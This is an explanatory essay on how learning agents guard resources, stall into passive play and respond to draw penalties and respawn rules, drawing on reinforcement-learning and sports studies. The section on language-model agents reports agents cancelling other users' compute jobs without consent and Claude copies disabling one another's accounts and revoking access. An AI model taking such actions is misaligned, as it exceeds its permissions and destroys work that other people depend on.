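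The aggressors received no reward for shooting, but they were trained alongside agents that did. This was enough to make them invade and seize territory for its ordinary rewards. An agent's readiness to exclude others can therefore depend on which agents it trained with, even when its own rewards stay the same.

These scenarios are tests, and their descriptions mostly explain what a capable agent ought to do, so they are weaker evidence of what agents usually do. In the 2021 experiments, agents trained to maximise the group's total reward in two other games in the collection did well with each other but poorly with strangers, who could exploit them because they had learned only to cooperate. A peaceful border may be just as fragile if no agent tried to cross it during training.

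### Denying rivals their tools

In the hide-and-seek experiment described earlier, hiders kept tools, rather than a prize, from their rivals. The approximate timeline below, from Baker and colleagues, shows how much training it took for each strategy to appear. Each new strategy was a response to the other team's latest success.

| Total games played | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run |
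| 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers climb in using ramps |
| 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena |
| 380 million | Seekers ride boxes to the forts |
| Later | Hiders lock the boxes before building |

The seekers took 75 million games to discover that they could use ramps to enter the forts, and the hiders took only about 10 million more to learn to take the ramps away. In a separate measurement with the standard settings, training reached the ramp-locking stage after 132 million games, or 34 hours on a large computing system. The full sequence appeared in all three independent training runs that Baker and colleagues plotted.

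The hiders could keep tools from the seekers because the rules gave them a head start. The seekers could not move for the first 96 of the game's 240 steps. This was meant to give the hiders time to get away or change their surroundings, but it also let them reach every ramp first. Even with the head start, one or two hiders often ran out of time before they had locked everything. Teams of two and three locked 25% and 36% more boxes, respectively, than a single hider.

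Hiders still kept the ramp from seekers in a simpler arena where agents could lock boxes but not ramps. They dragged the ramp into their room and blocked the doors behind it. Removing the inner walls and putting only one hider against one seeker had a larger effect. The agents never progressed to using ramps during training, and the hider ran away, using boxes as movable shields.

#### Forts around food

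Baker and colleagues also ran versions of the game with food, which are closer to guarding in the ordinary sense. In one, hiders could eat from five pellets in the middle of the arena, but only while no seeker could see any of them. The hiders learned to lock up the ramps and build their fort around the food. How much they ate depended on how safe the fort was, so consumption levelled off when the seekers learned to use ramps and rose again when the hiders learned to keep the ramps from them.

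In another version, each pellet vanished when eaten and a new one appeared elsewhere within a central square. A small fort was no longer enough, because the next pellet might appear outside it. When the square's sides were one-fifth the length of the arena's, the hiders learned to enclose the entire square after about 45 billion steps of experience. When the sides were one-sixth, the hiders needed only 15 billion. When the sides were one-quarter, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort to protect themselves.

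Going from one-fifth to one-quarter increases the area to be enclosed by a little over half. For agents with this much time and this many boxes, that was enough to make the resource not worth fencing. The threshold may also reflect how hard the larger fort was to discover by trial and error. Baker and colleagues report what the agents did by the end of training, which doesn't show whether a large fort would have been worth building.

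In one game, the hiders' only task was to protect 50 pellets spread over a wide area, and they lost 3 points for each pellet a seeker ate. The researchers expected them to build a large fort around as much food as possible. Instead, the hiders used the opening phase, while the two seekers were motionless, to push them into a corner and wall them in with boxes. This took far less material than enclosing the pellets would have. Making the food harder to fence in would not have prevented this, but making the seekers impossible to push or shortening the time they stood still might have.

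### City walls and protected forests

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Collective Intelligence from Massive-Agent Cooperation and Competition*, found exclusion on a much larger scale than in hide-and-seek, where teams had at most three members. They studied Lux, a strategy game in which each team can control hundreds of units. Workers gather wood, coal and uranium and build city tiles, which need fuel to survive the night. The team with more city tiles after 360 turns wins.

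A worker can't enter a square that holds an enemy worker or city tile, so teams can use both as obstacles. During self-play, the teams learned to build city tiles in long rows, which the researchers compare to the Great Wall, and to line up workers diagonally across the map. Because workers move only up, down, left and right, an enemy can't pass between two diagonally adjacent workers. The line moved forwards and backwards together, and when one worker died, another nearby replaced it.

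The trained teams built walls of city tiles near the woods to keep the enemy away, and they left trees standing so the forests could regrow. Wood is the only resource in Lux that grows back. It grows by 2.5% per turn, but a cleared square stays empty. A square with 200 units gains 5 per turn, while a single worker can remove 20. In some games the trained teams collected more than five times as much wood as the map had held at the start.

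This resembles the armed agent's apple patch, where keeping others out also made it worthwhile to wait. In Lux, however, the teams stopped holding back shortly before the last turn. Because the trees would be useless to them after the game, they cut down all the ones they had protected and turned the fuel into as many city tiles as possible.

The comparison is limited in two ways. First, one central network controls all of a team's units in Lux, so workers on the same team never compete with each other for a tree. Second, the evidence about the walls is largely descriptive. Chen and colleagues counted how often five or more workers stood in a diagonal row and found that this generally increased with training, which suggests that the formation is learned rather than accidental. They did not compare otherwise identical teams with and without the formation, so it is unknown how much it helps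 a team win.

### Do language-model agents do the same?

The agents described above began with random actions and learned from millions of steps of reward. More recently, researchers have put agents built on large language models into shared environments. These agents start with a good deal of knowledge about property, scarcity and negotiation from their training text, and they receive their goals as written instructions. Most experiments with them so far have found failures other than hoarding or exclusion.

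In GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a renewable resource such as a fishery, most groups overuse the resource and fail to preserve it, according to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026). *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that most of these failures happen because the agents can't reason about the long-term effects of what they take. But GovSim is a poor test of exclusion, because every agent has the same role and the same right to harvest. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* proposes a simulation in which one agent can seize everything left in the pool.

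Groups of agents can also leave a resource idle without anyone shutting others out. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents chose between two services without seeing one another's choices. After learning that one service had begun to work again, they could all switch to it and leave the other empty, even though each agent's choice was sensible by itself.

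Staying close to a resource is also weak evidence of guarding, because an agent that has enough may stop moving without keeping others away. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that agents gathered around two energy-rich patches. Those running on GPT-4.1-mini settled there once they had plenty, while those running on GPT-4o kept exploring.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes an experiment in which between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent that ran jobs on a shared overnight computing budget. In one scenario, the jobs needed nearly three times the available budget. Agents could message one another and could cancel or shrink one another's jobs.

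The most common problem was inaction. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Paliskara and colleagues call this stalling, but they don't show that the idle agents gained by waiting, as a fencer or a player with a lead would. They think this happened because no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size.

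Some agents did remove their rivals' work. Those running on GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank other agents' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Claude Sonnet 5 and never for Claude Opus 5. Another language model judged whether the affected agent had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgments against those of people. Runs with interference usually achieved more than runs of the same scenario without it. This may be because removing some users from an overloaded resource helped the group at those users' expense, as with the beam in the apple game, or because more active teams both interfered more and finished more work. The study reports interference with individual jobs but no lasting attempt to hoard the budget or bar others from it.

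Language-model agents have shut rivals out when their goals were incompatible. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers watched three copies of the same Claude model for four hours. Each copy had to rewrite the same piece of server software in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. According to *When AI Agents Clash*, a news report on the study, the agents interpreted the changes they noticed as deliberate obstruction and escalated to disabling one another's accounts and revoking access.

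This is resource denial in the full sense, and it arose without any training on the task, but the instructions made it hard to avoid. Players in Territory can each keep a room, and the computing budget could cover the most important jobs of several users. Three agents that must each convert the same program into a different language cannot split it that way, and any agent that leaves the others with access risks losing its own work.

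## Why does self-play drift into passive play, and does punishing draws cure it?

In hide-and-seek, self-play produced an arms race in which each team learned to counter the other's newest strategy. Self-play can also produce a policy whose two copies leave each other alone until time runs out. The waiting game described earlier shows how a program can learn to play this passively even though nothing in its reward encourages it.

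### How the drift happens

Suppose a policy trains against a copy of itself, and at the start each attacks in half its games. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. An attack against a copy that waits succeeds three times in ten, so it earns −0.4 on average, while an attack against another attacker earns 0 on average. Attacking therefore earns −0.2 overall and waiting earns 0.2, so the learning algorithm makes attacks rarer.

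By the time the copies attack in only one game in ten, an attack earns −0.36, because it nearly always meets an opponent that has stayed back to defend. Waiting earns 0.04. Waiting beats attacking by 0.4 at every stage, so nothing slows the drift until the copies stop attacking. The change doesn't improve the policy's average score, which stays at zero because the policy is playing itself in a zero-sum game.

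So far, the program has simply found the equilibrium. But a success rate of three in ten may reflect the program's lack of skill more than the rules of the game. An attack often takes several well-timed steps, which a program acting almost at random rarely gets right, while its opponent may only need to hold its position. If practice would raise the success rate to six in ten, a skilled attacker would gain 0.2 on average against a copy that waits, and mutual waiting would not be an equilibrium. The program never reaches that level because it stops attacking while it is still bad at it. Passive play can therefore be either an equilibrium or a failure to learn, and the two need different remedies.

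Draws also give a learning program little to work with. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, train language models by self-play on two-player text games, with a win worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. As in many such methods, each update depends on the difference

*R* − *b*,

where *R* is the result of a game and *b* is the result the algorithm expected. A positive difference makes the actions taken in that game more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If every game is a draw, *R* and *b* are both 0, and further games teach the policy nothing.

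A draw value of zero doesn't always lead to this. Li and colleagues report that draws remain rare across their collection, which includes 336 variants of placement, betting and negotiation games. In some of these games, holding back doesn't stop someone from winning. For example, a betting game that ends with players showing their cards usually has a winner even if nobody raises.

### A war game in which both sides began to pass

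In early 2026, a hobbyist called Kindwind saw the drift into passive play while training a program to play Axis & Allies, a board game about the Second World War. Kindwind described the project in *Game Engine Rules (AI Training)*, a thread on the forum of the strategy game TripleA. The program used a neural network and a search through possible moves, like DeepMind's AlphaZero. The game has 143 territories, five powers in two teams, and about 166,000 possible actions. Kindwind doesn't really code, and relied on AI tools to write the program and apparently the status reports too.

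Before playing itself, the network learned from 5,000 games played by ProAI, a rule-based program. With the help of search, it could beat ProAI every time as the Axis, though it played the Allies poorly. Kindwind then let it play itself overnight for four generations, each a round of games followed by further training. The pass rate rose from 21% to 43%, and games stalled at the maximum length. According to the status report, both sides had learned that doing nothing led to a draw, which seemed safe.

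Some passing is normal in a game with several phases to each turn, so an increase in passing is better evidence of passive play than the amount of passing. Clumsy early attacks can't fully explain the increase, because the network already knew how to win with one of the two sides at the start, and self-play can make a program give up skills it has already learned.

### Rewards that teach caution

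Designers often add rewards for intermediate behaviour to speed up learning or encourage a certain style of play. This practice, called reward shaping, can make agents passive in a game where they would otherwise compete.

Wang and Soatto tested two such rewards in *MiniHedgemony*, a student project for Stanford's *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026, though the paper's footer gives 2025). They simplified a war game that the research organisation RAND had developed for defence planners. An attacker and a defender allocate limited resources over 20 turns, moving simultaneously and seeing only part of the state.

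Wang and Soatto varied the reward but kept the game and the training method the same as far as possible. One version of the reward followed the game's own scoring rules, a loss-averse version penalised bad outcomes more heavily, and an action-cost version discouraged unnecessary or expensive actions. Each side first trained for 150 million steps against a rule-based opponent, so that self-play would not begin with two random policies reinforcing each other's bad play. It then trained against saved earlier versions of the other side.

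Under the game's own scoring, later versions consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations. Under the other two rewards, the agents explored less and more games ran out of time. In several runs, both sides learned to protect their scores instead of forcing a decision. Attacking doesn't seem to have been too hard to learn, because under the game's own scoring the attacking side's rating rose about 1.8 times as fast as the defending side's for the same amount of training.

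In the waiting game, such terms can strongly discourage an attack. If losses count double, a lone attack that succeeds three times in ten is worth 0.3 − 1.4 = −1.1, compared with −0.4 before. Attacking an opponent that waits is then worthwhile only if the attack succeeds more than two times in three. Subtracting 0.2 from the score for each attack instead raises the required success rate from 50% to 60%, as would making a draw worth 0.2.

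Wang and Soatto think their extra reward terms rewarded caution a second time, since the game already rewards players for hedging. That is plausible, but training was also fragile for other reasons. In one earlier configuration, the agents improved, then collapsed and only partly recovered. Adding a penalty for moving too far from a saved policy made training more stable. Wang and Soatto had hoped to compare the playing styles that different rewards produced, but the agents with extra terms never improved reliably enough for a fair comparison.

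### Added rewards that leave the incentives alone

A designer might try to cure passive play by giving an agent a reward of 0.1 for every step towards its opponent. The agent can then collect the reward repeatedly by stepping forward and back, and may learn to stall this way instead of fighting.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential:

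*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where *s*′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor. Say the agent's starting place has a potential of 0 and the place one step closer to the opponent has a potential of 0.1. With γ at 0.99, stepping forward pays 0.099 and stepping back costs 0.1. The cost comes one step later, so its discounted value is also 0.099, and the round trip earns nothing.

The same thing happens over a whole game. The potential of each situation along the way enters the total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so for a game of *T* steps the discounted payments add up to

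γ^*T* Φ(*s*_*T*) − Φ(*s*_0).

If the potential at the end of the game is always zero, only −Φ(*s*_0) remains, and the agent can't affect that. Every policy's score shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. If the final potential isn't set to zero, the agent's score also depends on where it is when time runs out, and the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

Wang and Soatto summarise Ng and colleagues as showing that only potential-based rewards are sure to preserve the best policy. Loss aversion and action costs depend on outcomes and actions, not on a change in potential, so Wang and Soatto expected them to move the equilibrium. They also cite a 2011 paper by Devlin and Kudenko, which showed that in games with several learners, potential-based rewards leave the equilibria in place but can change which one the agents reach.

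This limits what potential-based shaping can do about passive play. If agents wait because they never learned to attack, shaping can guide them through the steps of an attack without changing the game's equilibria. But if mutual waiting is the only equilibrium, it will still be the only one after shaping, even if the extra rewards help early in training.

Shaping can also make agents less aggressive. According to *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the developers of an earlier agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game, found that self-play without shaping led to an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. An agent trained with potential-based shaping won 71.9% of its games against the one trained without shaping.

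The newer agent reached superhuman play with rewards only for winning and losing, even though its self-play games averaged about 730 turns. In a smaller comparison, with four training runs for each type of reward, the runs with shaping led those without it by 150 rating points after 24 hours, equivalent to scoring about 70% against them. The lead fell to 90 points after 48 hours. Shaping seems to have sped up learning in this comparison, and the researchers expect its advantage to shrink further with more training.

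Another option is to start with an arbitrary reward and then withdraw it. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues did this with simulated wrestlers in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017). In their Sumo game, two agents with human-like or four-legged bodies try to knock each other down or push each other out of a round ring. A body that moves at random has almost no chance of winning, so each agent initially earned a reward at every step for staying upright and near the centre. The researchers reduced this reward to zero over the first 500 rounds of training. Such rewards typically lasted for only 10–15% of the training.

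Agents that kept the reward throughout learned only to stand up and move towards the centre, and agents that did not keep it beat them easily. The size of the reward helps explain this, because a human-like agent could earn up to 5 per step for staying upright. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.995, earning 5 per step forever is worth 1,000, the same as winning the match. These agents just stood there even though a draw gave each of them a penalty of 1,000, the same as a loss.

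### What a draw penalty does to the waiting game

Unlike potential-based shaping, a draw penalty is meant to change the equilibrium. In the waiting game, it does so only when the draw value *d* falls below −*a*, where *a* is the defender's edge (0.4 in the running example). A milder penalty leaves the equilibrium unchanged and only makes both agents worse off.

Once *d* is below −*a*, each agent wants to do the opposite of its rival. If the rival always waits, attacking is better, and if the rival always attacks, waiting is better. Suppose the rival attacks with probability *q*. Attacking then earns −*a*(1 − *q*) and waiting earns *aq* + *d*(1 − *q*). The two are equal when

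*q* = 1 + *a*/*d*.

If both sides attack with this probability, neither can gain by changing only its own policy. The table shows the results for a defender's edge of 0.4.

| Draw value | Each side attacks | Both sides wait | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 100% | 0 |
| −0.3 | never | 100% | −0.30 |
| −0.5 | 20% | 64% | −0.32 |
| −1 | 60% | 16% | −0.16 |
| −2 | 80% | 4% | −0.08 |

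Nearly two-thirds of games still end in a draw when a draw is half as bad as a loss, and about one in six do when it is just as bad. Past the threshold, both sides wait with probability (*a*/*d*)², so doubling the penalty cuts the number of draws to a quarter. The agents do worst when *d* is exactly −0.4, where both still wait every time and each loses 0.4 per game.

Each side would still prefer the other to attack, since a lone attacker averages −0.4 and the defender +0.4. The game therefore also has two unequal equilibria, in which one side always attacks and the other always waits. A single policy that plays both sides and can't tell them apart can't reach either equilibrium, and will move towards the mixture in the table. Two agents that learn separately can settle into these fixed roles, as Reddi and Vinnicombe's agents did.

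The game is also no longer zero-sum. With *d* at −0.5, the two sides' payoffs in a draw sum to −1, so they share an interest in avoiding draws. If they took turns as the lone attacker, each would average 0 instead of −0.32.

A heavy penalty also encourages bad attacks. When *d* is −0.5, attacking a side that waits is worthwhile if the attack succeeds more than 25% of the time. When *d* is −1, any chance of success is enough. An agent trained with that penalty attacks 60% of the time. In a tournament where a draw is neutral, it will lose an average of 0.24 per game to an opponent that always waits.

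If a draw penalty is introduced after two agents have stopped attacking, every game still ends in a draw and returns, say, −0.5. The expected return *b* soon falls to −0.5, so *R* − *b* is zero again and the agents still learn nothing. The penalty affects learning only when one of them happens to attack. An attack returns −0.4 on average, which is 0.1 better than expected, whereas without the penalty it would have been 0.4 worse. A designer who introduces the penalty late may therefore have to add random exploration to produce the first attacks.

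### Draw penalties in practice

After the overnight run, Kindwind introduced seven anti-stalling measures at once. A draw now counted as −0.5 for both sides, and a quick win was worth more than a slow one. The search explored non-passing moves more aggressively. A side resigned if it rated its position below −0.9 for three rounds in a row. Kindwind also added random exploration and reduced the maximum game length.

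The next run crashed after five generations. At first the pass rate stayed at about 20%, and the average game fell from 993 moves to 833. Some stalling returned between the third and fifth generations, when the pass rate was 37% and seven games were drawn. In the sixth generation, four of the first seven games ran to exactly 1,500 moves, presumably the limit.

It is impossible to say which of the changes helped, because so many were made together and there were so few games. The waiting game suggests one reason the improvement might not last: a penalty of half a loss may be too small if attacks usually fail.

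Another possible reason is that a losing side could still gain by stalling, because a draw scored −0.5 and a loss scored −1. The resignation rule should have prevented this, but it relied on the program's estimate of its position. A side with no hope of winning but an even chance of a draw would rate its position at −0.75 and play on. It would resign only once its chance of a draw fell below one in five.

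The Allies were in fact much weaker, winning only 89 of 1,460 games over 195 generations. By then the program averaged 12 seaborne assaults per game, so it was not simply passing, but Kindwind gave no new figures for passes or draws in later posts. By July 2026 Kindwind had abandoned the custom game engine and switched to a language model.

Bansal and colleagues had already used a harsher penalty in Sumo, where a win was worth 1,000 and both a loss and a draw were worth −1,000. They applied the same rule in a race called Run to Goal, where both agents lost 1,000 if neither reached its goal. Once the reward for standing was gone, the Sumo agents learned to fight. Some knocked opponents over with their heads. In one run, an agent learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step out of the way at the edge of the ring.

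Some matches still ended in draws despite the penalty. In a Sumo tournament between agents that had trained against different selections of past opponents, the two sides' combined win rates imply that about 18% of matches between human-like agents and 22% of those between four-legged agents had no winner. The researchers did not report a comparison with agents trained without the penalty, so it is unclear how many draws it prevented. A draw could also mean that both agents fought hard and neither fell.

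Penalising one kind of undecided ending can lead players to seek another. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes language models that write chess engines and revise them after seeing how their games went. A game that reached 300 plies (moves by either side) scored 0, the same as a loss. After one of its games reached this limit, Claude Fable 5 changed its engine to value a draw more highly as the limit approached, from the equivalent of 0.6 pawns at ply 170 to 9 pawns at ply 280. In a later game, this rule kept the engine in play until its opponent made a mistake, and the engine won.

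Claude Opus 5 made a similar change to its engine for lost positions. When the engine was behind by at least 2.5 pawns, it valued a draw as highly as a 1.2-pawn lead, and in one game it tried to force a draw by repeating moves. A player that expects to lose benefits from a draw unless the rules score a draw at least as badly as a loss.

A rule can also penalise just one player. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) proposes counting repetition as a loss for White. Under the current rules, a player in trouble can use repetition to escape defeat. All 12 classical games of the 2018 world championship match ended in draws.

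In the waiting game, such a rule would make mutual waiting worth −1 to White and 1 to Black. White then always attacks and Black always waits, so no game ends in a deadlock, and the game is still zero-sum. But White loses 0.4 per game on average, and Black has even more reason to wait. The rule would be fair only if White had a compensating advantage, such as moving first, or if the players alternated colours.

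### Three points for a win

Football leagues have tried a milder version of the draw penalty. A win used to earn two points and a draw one, so a draw was worth halfway between a win and a loss. England raised a win to three points in 1981, and other European leagues followed in 1995. On the scale used here, where a win is 1 and a loss −1, this lowered the value of a draw from 0 to −1/3. A team that could settle for a draw now gains by gambling if its chance of winning is above one in three, rather than above one in two. But with a defender's edge of 0.4, both sides would still wait.

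The change also made a lead more valuable, because a leading team that concedes an equaliser now loses two points instead of one. The rule therefore encourages teams to attack when the score is level but to defend once they are ahead.

*Sabotage in Tournaments* (Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, 2005) found evidence of both effects by comparing teams' behaviour in league matches with the same teams' behaviour in a competition where the incentives had not changed. After the league's incentives changed, teams put more effort into attacking but also into sabotage, meaning efforts to spoil the opponent's play, and scoring did not change overall. Teams that were ahead used more defenders, scored fewer goals and allowed their opponents fewer attempts. The change in incentives also reduced attendance.

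In Spain, leading teams also became more willing to break the rules. *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage* (del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons, 2010) compared the last first-division season that awarded two points for a win with the first that awarded three.

| Red cards per match | 1994–95 (two points) | 1995–96 (three points) |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that were behind | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Teams that were level | 0.12 | 0.16 |
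| Teams that were ahead | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| All teams | 0.39 | 0.45 |

These raw figures don't account for how long teams spent ahead, level or behind, but del Corral and colleagues also found the increase among leading teams in a statistical analysis designed to adjust for such differences. They chose consecutive seasons because the players and teams were mostly the same and no other rule had changed. Two seasons in one league is a small sample, and red cards include only the offences that referees saw and punished.

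Del Corral and colleagues review studies from other countries, which also found mixed effects. In Portugal, favourites scored more goals after the change, but underdogs defended more and scored fewer. In England, the average number of goals per match stayed the same, but its variability changed. In Germany, teams that were ahead played more defensively, and both sides had fewer shots. Unlike football, the waiting game has no scoreline, so it can't show what happens after an attack succeeds.

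From the 1999–2000 season, North American ice hockey tried to reduce ties by giving a team that lost in overtime one point instead of none. Fewer games ended in ties, but more went to overtime. The two teams received two points in total if a game was settled in normal time and three if it was settled in overtime, so teams that were level near the end of normal time both had a reason to let the clock run.

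## Does respawning break a guard's hold or reward it?

Respawning, the return of a used resource or a removed player, changes what a guard can keep control of. A resource is much more worth guarding if it always returns to the same spot than if it returns somewhere unpredictable. Bringing removed players back limits what anyone gains by attacking them, but it can also let an attacker wait for them where they return.

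### A resource that moves

In this version, *n* sites replace the single apple tree. Every five steps, a new apple appears at one of them, and each site is equally likely. One agent stays at a single site and takes every apple that appears there, which gives it 1/*n* of the apples. The other agent roams and takes the rest. If both roamed, each would get half.

| Sites | Guard's share | Share if both roam |
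|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 50% |

A guard gets every apple when there is one site. Guarding makes no difference when there are two and leaves the guard with fewer apples when there are three or more. The same holds if the agents are competing for the larger total, because every apple the guard misses goes to its rival.

This example assumes that the guard never loses an apple at its own site and faces no penalty for staying there. It also assumes that neither agent knows the next site in advance, that both roam equally well, and that a lone roamer can reach each apple before the next one appears. With any penalty for staying, guarding is already worse than roaming when there are two sites. A slower agent may guard when a faster one would not. If it would get only a quarter of the apples by roaming, it does better to guard when there are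 three sites and breaks even at four.

Holding one site pays as long as there are fewer sites than agents, because *k* equally good roamers each get only 1/*k* of the crop. Three sites are enough to discourage guarding between two agents, but twelve agents would need at least thirteen, unless the effort of turning away so many rivals discouraged guarding with fewer sites.

#### Warnings, doorways and timers

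Some games announce where the next apple will appear. If both agents have time to get there, the number of sites no longer matters, because the agents compete for one known site at a time. An agent that can hold off its rival at each announced site gets every apple, whereas a guard at one of ten sites would get only a tenth of them if there were no warning.

A doorway lets a guard hold several sites at once. Suppose six of ten sites lie in a room with one entrance. An agent standing in the entrance controls 60% of the resources, which is more than it would get by roaming, even though no single site is worth guarding. The hiders in Baker and colleagues' experiment did something similar when their food kept moving, walling in the whole area where it could appear.

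Extra entrances make a room less attractive to guard. With four agents, roaming brings each a quarter of the crop. Two partners guarding a room with two entrances get 30% each, so guarding is still better than roaming. If the same room had three entrances and needed three partners, each would get only 20% and would do better to roam.

Agents can fail to hold a room with a second entrance even when holding it would earn them more reward. When designing the Melting Pot games, Leibo and colleagues knew that agents had great difficulty learning to defend a room in pairs, so they produced suitable partners by penalising agents during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room. The agents learned not to cross the line, and each guarded one entrance and harvested its own side.

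Fixed respawn timers help an agent that can track them. Suppose five sites form a ring, five steps apart, and each apple grows back exactly 25 steps after it is picked. One agent can walk the ring in 25 steps and collect every apple as it ripens, without guarding any site. A rival that arrives at other times finds the sites bare.

If each empty site instead has a 1-in-25 chance of growing an apple at every step, the walker finds an apple on only 64% of its visits. Some apples grow after it has passed, and a rival can pick them. At a single valuable site, though, random timing can encourage camping, because a player who doesn't know when to come back for the prize must stay to be sure of getting there first. Randomising where prizes appear therefore discourages camping more reliably than randomising when they appear.

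Unpredictable timing may deter animals from guarding food, because they usually have other things to do than wait. Goldberg, Grant and Lefebvre (2001), in *Effects of the temporal predictability and spatial clumping of food*, studied how the predictability of food in time and its clumping in space affect aggression among Zenaida doves. These birds switch from feeding peacefully in groups to defending food when it becomes clumped and predictable. But a program that loses nothing by holding a site and has nothing else to do might wait there for as long as the game lasts, even if respawns are random.

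An agent can camp at a site without denying it to anyone. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had language models write programs for ten agents playing Gathering, with about 120 apple sites and a fixed 25-step respawn timer. One program assigned each agent the sites it could reach soonest. Each agent picked any ripe apples there and then waited at the nearest empty site for the next one, and none fired its beam.

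If someone picked every apple the moment it grew back, the ten agents would collect about 4.8 apples per step. Programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4.59 when the model received information about equality and peace as well as the average reward. But all ten agents ran the same program, so the result doesn't show whether this peaceful division would last if one agent ignored it.

### What an attacker gains by removing a rival

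Returning players affect a different decision. At the original apple tree, a guard that removes its only rival collects the whole crop instead of half of it until the rival returns. If apples grow at a rate of *f* per step and the rival is out for *T* steps, the attack pays when

*T* × *f*/2 > cost of the attack.

With *f* at 0.2 and *T* at 25, this gives the gain of 2.5 apples worked out earlier, while the attacker gives up one apple to aim. Shortening the removal time directly weakens the incentive to shoot. At ten steps the attacker would break even, and at anything shorter it would lose by attacking.

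An agent's removal time includes the walk back. In a harvesting game from *OpenSocialJax* (2026), an agent hit by the beam returns to a starting point and can't act for 12 steps. The agents are told that being hit also loses them the time it takes to walk back. If the walk takes 15 steps, the agent is away from its apples for 27 steps, and eliminating the 12-step freeze would still leave it away for 15.

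The table applies removal times from several games to the two-player apple tree. In HarvestPatch, an apple game from *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), removed players return at a random location. The 200-step figure comes from Melting Pot games where players collect resources, then challenge one another, and the loser drops out for a while.

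| Game that uses this removal time | Steps out | Apples gained at the tree |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenSocialJax* harvesting game | 12, plus the walk | 1.2, plus 0.1 per step of the walk |
| Gathering, in Gallego's version | 25 | 2.5 |
| HarvestPatch | 50 | 5 |
| Melting Pot challenge games | 200 | 20 |
| Territory | Rest of the game | Up to 100 in 1,000 steps |

These figures ignore discounting. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would value even an endless removal at only about 10 apples.

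Permanent removal is the limiting case, in which *T* is the number of steps left in the game. An attack is worth most at the start and, if it loses the attacker one apple, is worthwhile until the last ten steps. Leibo and colleagues, who designed Melting Pot, reason similarly about Territory: Open, where one test adds a visitor that claims as much ground as it can but seldom fires. They write that the best response is often to remove the visitor early, so that the others can divide the territory peacefully.

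#### When there is more than one rival

With *k* agents sharing the crop equally, removing one raises the share of everyone who remains, so the attacker keeps only part of the benefit. Its income rises by

*f*/(*k* − 1) − *f*/*k* = *f*/(*k*(*k* − 1))

per step. At the tree, removing one of three rivals for 25 steps is worth about 0.4 apples to the attacker, less than the apple it gives up. Yet an agent that keeps all three rivals away does better than one that shares, as the earlier calculation for guarding showed. An agent learning by trial and error may therefore have to get through a stage in which its attacks lose apples before it discovers that full exclusion pays.

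The same calculation shows why fighting made little sense in Gallego's ten-agent game. With 4.8 apples growing per step, removing one agent for 25 steps gives each of the others about 1.3 extra apples. Each agent normally collects about 0.5 apples per step, so an agent that spends three steps attacking misses slightly more apples than it gains.

Some of the programs fought anyway. When the language model was given only the average reward between attempts, one of its programs shot at close targets and chased wounded opponents up to eight squares away. Gallego concluded that this wasted actions. The waste may have been small or confined to some programs, since the average harvest was nearly the same with the fuller feedback: 4.59 apples per step against 4.58 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 3.53 against 3.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

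### Scarcity and removal time in Gathering

In the original Gathering experiment, Leibo and colleagues varied how long an apple took to respawn and how long a player hit twice by the beam stayed out of the game. Two agents trained for 40 million steps in each setting. The researchers measured aggression by counting how often the agents fired and dividing by the time both were in play.

Agents became highly aggressive when apples grew back slowly or removal lasted a long time, and less so when apples were plentiful or removal was short. These differences mostly appeared early in training and persisted. When further training changed how often agents fired, they almost always fired more.

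The effect of removal time is what the formula predicts. The effect of scarcity is harder to explain, because *T* × *f*/2 gets smaller as apples become scarcer. The formula also assumes that one agent can eat everything that grows. Suppose an agent can pick at most *m* apples per step. Removing the rival then raises its income by

min(*m*, *f*) − min(*m*, *f*/2)

per step. If *m* is 0.5, the gain is 0.1 when apples grow at 0.2 per step, rises to 0.25 when they grow at 0.5, and falls back to 0.1 at 0.8. From 1 upwards it is zero, because half the crop is already as much as the agent can eat. This explains why even patient agents in Gathering left each other alone when apples grew back very quickly.

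When apples are scarce, an agent gains less from attacking but also gives up less, because a shot in Gathering takes only time that could have gone to picking apples. An attacker that spends *s* steps on an attack gives up about *s* × *f*/2 apples and gains *T* × *f*/2, so the attack is worthwhile whenever the removal lasts longer than the attack, however scarce the apples are. Agents waiting for an apple also have more spare steps in which to fire. The measure counts shots, not hits, so some of the extra aggression may have been idle shooting.

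In animals, by contrast, defence should usually peak at intermediate levels of abundance, according to *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds*. When food is very sparse, an animal may need a larger area than it can efficiently defend. In Gathering, scarcer apples returned more slowly but were no further apart, so a guard never had to cover more ground. Making a resource scarcer by spreading it out might therefore reduce fighting, while slowing its return might increase it.

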